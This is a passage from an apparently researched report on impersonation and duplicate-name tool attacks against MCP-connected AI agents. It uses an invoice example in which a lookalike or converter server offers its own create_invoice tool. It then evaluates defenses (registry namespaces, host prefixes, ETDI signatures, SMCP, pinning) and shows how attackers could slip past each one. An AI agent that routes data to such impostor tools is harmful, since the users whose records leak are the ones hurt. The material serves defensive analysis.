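Still, the lack of reported cases is some evidence that duplicate-tool attacks are rare, at least as public campaigns. Pillar published its findings on Deadbugz about a day after the attacker sent the proposed changes, before anyone had merged one. Researchers would probably also have noticed a campaign that spread copied tools through public repositories, but they would be much less likely to notice an attack on a single company whose agents use a known set of tools.

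## Registry, namespace and signing defenses

In the known incidents, the attack succeeded at installation, when a person trusted the wrong server. The official MCP Registry addresses this risk by tying each server's name to an account or domain that the publisher controls. A publisher who logs in through GitHub can use only names that begin with io.github and the account name, such as io.github.alice/weather-server. A publisher who proves control of a domain can use names that begin with the parts of that domain in reverse order, such as com.example for example.com.

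### How the official registry checks a name

To prove control of a domain, the publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes the public key and signs the login with the private one. Model Context Protocol's instructions let the publisher put the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The registry fetches the key and checks the signature. To use a GitHub organization's name, the publisher must be an Owner of the organization. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could overwrite the organization's servers.

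The registry also compares the listing with the software it points to. An npm package, for example, must contain the server's registry name in its settings file, according to the Model Context Protocol's publishing guide. This prevents someone from listing another developer's package as their own.

Suppose Acme owns acmebilling.com. An attacker can't publish under com.acmebilling, but can buy acme-billing.com or open a GitHub account called acmebilling-official, and will then pass every check. The registry verifies only that the publisher controls the domain or account, so it can't detect that the bookkeeper meant a different company. Namespaces also don't cover tool names, so a currency converter with a genuine server name can still offer a tool called create_invoice.

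The registry checks who controls an account or domain at the time of publishing, so someone who has claimed an abandoned account or an expired domain would presumably pass too. Old keys are also a risk because the registry tries every valid key in a domain's records. If Acme adds a new key without removing the old one, a former employee with a copy of the old key could keep publishing as Acme.

Human review won't catch much name squatting in advance. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the maintainers don't remove a server for doing the same thing as another. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbids listings that falsely imply affiliation with a third party, so Acme could report an impostor and probably get it removed, but only after finding it.

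The registry holds descriptions of servers, but the code sits on npm, PyPI or elsewhere, and anyone can install it from there without using the registry. Registry namespaces have no effect on attacks that use these other routes. The attacker behind postmark-mcp used npm, and the fake crypto-exchange servers that Apiiro found spread through GitHub search.

Even a user who starts from a catalog may never see the verified name. The MCP project intends the registry mainly for marketplaces, which copy its data and present it in their own way, and advises host applications to read those marketplaces rather than the registry itself. One marketplace might show com.acmebilling in full, while another shows only "Acme Billing" and a logo. Some also add a step for publishers. GitHub asks them to email a request for inclusion after publishing in the official registry, according to its guide *How to find,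 install, and manage MCP servers*.

The official registry is the most widely adopted defense discussed here, though it is still officially in preview. Its size doesn't show whether verified names have reduced mistaken installations.

### Prefixes and dispatch inside the host

Once the bookkeeper has connected both servers, only the host can keep their tools apart. In a sound design, the host gives each connection its own identifier and stores each tool under a name that combines this identifier with the tool's name, such as acme-billing/create_invoice or converter/create_invoice. The host shows the model these combined names and uses them to send each call to the right server.

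A visible prefix doesn't prove that dispatch is correct, as Li and Gao's tests of Cursor showed. Hosts change quickly, so a result from 2025 is weak evidence about the version someone is running now. A company can easily repeat Li and Gao's two-server test on its own host, then swap the servers' order and run it again.

A prefix taken from the user's own settings is safer than one taken from the server's self-declared name, but it doesn't help if the user is wrong about who made the server. A bookkeeper who installed the attacker's acme-billing-mcp, believing it was Acme's, would probably label it "acme-billing".

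Prefixes also give the model limited help in choosing a tool, since list order can easily outweigh a difference in names. Correct prefixes and lookup ensure that the call reaches the chosen server, but the model may still have chosen the wrong one.

A host could instead refuse to load a second tool with a name already in use. This protects the bookkeeper if Acme's server connected first, but locks out the genuine tool if the converter did. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) warns of a similar problem, in which a client removes apparent duplicates and keeps the malicious one because it discovered that one first. Refusing duplicates would also block a legitimate tool when two honest servers both offer "search", and it would miss create-invoice. Asking the user which server to keep seems better than relying on connection order, provided the prompt identifies the servers by something they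 didn't supply themselves.

### A company registry with approved tools

A company can go further and restrict its agents to approved tools. In the design by Narajala and colleagues, an administrator registers each tool after a security review. The administrator also registers each agent, which receives its own credential.

To look for a tool, the agent logs in to the company's registry, which returns only the tools that policy allows that agent to use. To call one, the agent sends a separate request with the tool's unique ID. If policy permits the call, the registry issues a credential that works only for that tool and soon expires.

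In this system the bookkeeper's assistant would find Acme's create_invoice but not acme-billing-mcp, unless a reviewer had mistaken it for Acme's. The converter is harder to catch, because a reviewer who approves it for exchange rates has to notice that it also offers to write invoices. The short-lived credential helps against key theft, but if the assistant sends the invoice to the wrong tool, the customer's details are exposed even if the credential expires five minutes later.

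The registry also gives each tool a trust score based on whether its version is current, known vulnerabilities in its dependencies, and the vendor's record of fixing them. A policy can require a minimum score. These factors measure how well a tool is maintained, not whether its vendor is honest, so a new impostor with up-to-date dependencies might outscore Acme's real server. Narajala and colleagues leave the formula to future work, so nobody can yet check whether this would happen.

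The paper assumes a trusted administrator, which is odd because its own example involves a rogue administrator, who also changes the access policy so that agents use the malicious server. The system would handle that server like any other approved one. The paper mentions two-person review as a possible approval process, which would help if no single administrator could bypass it. It outlines an implementation but leaves testing, including simulated insider attacks, for later.

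### Signed tool definitions

Two of the same researchers, Narajala and Habler, worked with Bhatt to propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which adds signatures to the tool definitions that servers send. This check doesn't depend on a company's catalog. The paper's term for impersonation is "tool poisoning".

Under ETDI, Acme would create a public and a private key and keep the private key secret. With each release of create_invoice, it would use the private key to sign the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions together. The bookkeeper's host would check the signature with Acme's public key and reject the tool if the check failed.

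Next, the host looks for a version of the tool the user has already approved. If there is none, it prompts the user to approve the tool. If the version number has gone up, it requests approval for the new version. If the number is the same, the host compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition, with the one it stored at approval, and requests approval again if they differ. An older version triggers a warning, and local policy determines whether to allow it.

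This stops the converter from forging Acme's signature, but the converter can still sign its own create_invoice with its own key. The signature is valid and the host has no earlier copy, so the bookkeeper gets a request to approve a new tool called create_invoice. Bhatt and colleagues would let the host hide tools signed with untrusted keys, but then someone must decide which keys to trust. They suggest distributing keys with the host, through a trusted key registry, or through a certificate system. Each option has to connect a key to the company the bookkeeper means, and lookalike domains already pose this problem for the official registry.

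Copying a signature may be easier still. The signed items listed in the paper don't include the server's address, so an attacker could copy Acme's entire definition, including the signature, and offer it from another server. The copy would still pass the signature check. To prevent this, the host would have to confirm that the server holds Acme's key, or Acme would have to include its server's address in what it signs.

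ETDI also can't detect most changes to a server's code. When postmark-mcp turned malicious, its tool description did not need to change. With ETDI, users would have received a request to approve version 1.0.16, probably with nothing in it to suggest a hidden copy. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface to the definition. That would reveal a change in the requests a tool accepts, but a server can leak data without changing them.

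The ETDI proposal includes a policy check before each tool call, which could, for example, bar a currency converter from receiving customer records. ETDI has a prototype built on MCP's Python SDK, but the case for its security rests on argument, with no measured attack results.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes more extensive changes to the protocol. A trusted registry would verify every user, agent, server and tool and give each a 32-character identity code. Before a session begins, the agent and the server would prove their identities to each other with digital credentials. Each call would carry the tool's ID, the caller's identity and a record of who authorized the call, and a policy engine could refuse the call.

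In the invoice example, SMCP would make the call specify one particular tool instead of just the name create_invoice. Copying the tool's definition wouldn't be enough for an attacker, whose server would lack Acme's credential. SMCP's registry would also check that tool identifiers are unique and apply "strict naming policies" against lookalikes. But two tools with different identity codes can still both appear to the model as create_invoice. The paper also gives no rule for how similar two names may be.

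SMCP is a design supported by worked examples, and Hou and colleagues list integrating it into existing MCP software as a near-term goal. The July 2026 revision of MCP added a self-declared identity to results, but this is a much smaller step and can't replace a credential.

### Scanning and pinning before use

A user or a registry can also inspect a server before running it. The scanner MCPInspect checks whether a listing's links work, whether someone else could claim the linked account name, and whether the code and tool descriptions look dangerous. It could warn the bookkeeper about a listing for Acme's server that points to a deleted account. Its described checks don't include name similarity, so a clean-looking acme-billing-mcp would pass.

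A clean scan is also useful only if the code that was scanned is the code that later runs. One way to ensure this is pinning, which fixes the server to an exact version. Docker requires each entry in its MCP catalog to specify a commit, a particular state of the source code identified by a hash. Ordinary version tags are weaker, because a developer can delete a tag and recreate it on different code. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept a user from receiving the malicious update, although that user would still have been running an impostor's software.

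Pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin the other packages it needs. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Corelight in which a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP developer kit and a cryptography library. The program that launched the server ignored the project's lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of every dependency, and fetched whatever PyPI currently offered each time it rebuilt the environment.

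Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogs and its own lab. The recommended setup for 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. The sample wasn't random, but the problem is probably common because it comes from an ordinary way of launching servers.

Installing a server once and launching that copy directly can prevent its packages from changing between starts. Corelight installed five servers this way from their lock files and turned off update checks, and the installed packages never changed over two weeks and 457 starts. However, frozen software misses security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Users can't freeze a remote server because they don't have its code, and the operator can change it at any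 time.

### Which steps have the least protection

Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 13 existing defenses with their list of attacks. They judged whether each defense was in a position to stop an attack but did not test whether it did. According to their summary figures, the best defense covers 38% of the attacks that the host should stop, and ten of the 13 cover none of the attacks on the network connection.

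Their figures for the registry and supply chain, where they place name squatting, are unreliable. In the summary, ToolHive, a system for deploying MCP servers, covers 100% of registry attacks, but in the detailed table it covers none. MCIP covers 0% in the summary but several registry attacks in the detailed table. One of those is tool shadowing, in the sense of imitation, yet lookalike tool names usually got past MCIP in Yang and colleagues' tests.

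The analysis also leaves out tool confusion at dispatch, so the next table matches the defenses in this section to the steps of the invoice example.

| Defense | Installing the server | Merging the tool lists | The model's choice | Dispatch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry names | Shows who controls the name | No effect | No effect | No effect | In wide use, still a preview |
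| Host prefixes with matching lookup | No effect | Keeps both tools | Weak hint | Sends the call to the chosen server | Varies by host |
| Administrator-run registry | Blocks unapproved servers | Leaves out unapproved tools | Fewer tools to confuse | Checks permission for a specific tool ID | Untested design |
| ETDI | No effect | Can hide tools with untrusted signatures | No direct effect | Optional policy check | Prototype, no attack tests |
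| SMCP | Blocks unregistered servers | Gives each tool a unique ID | No direct effect | Checks the server's credential | Untested design |
| Full pinning, with dependencies | Keeps approved code unchanged | No effect | No effect | No effect | Held for five local servers |

The model's choice of tool has the least protection. Dispatch is ordinary software, so a host's developers can correct it without waiting for a new protocol. But when the host offers the model two plausible create_invoice tools, none of these defenses identifies the one the bookkeeper meant. The most dependable remedy is to remove the choice, for example by having the host offer only Acme's tools for billing tasks.
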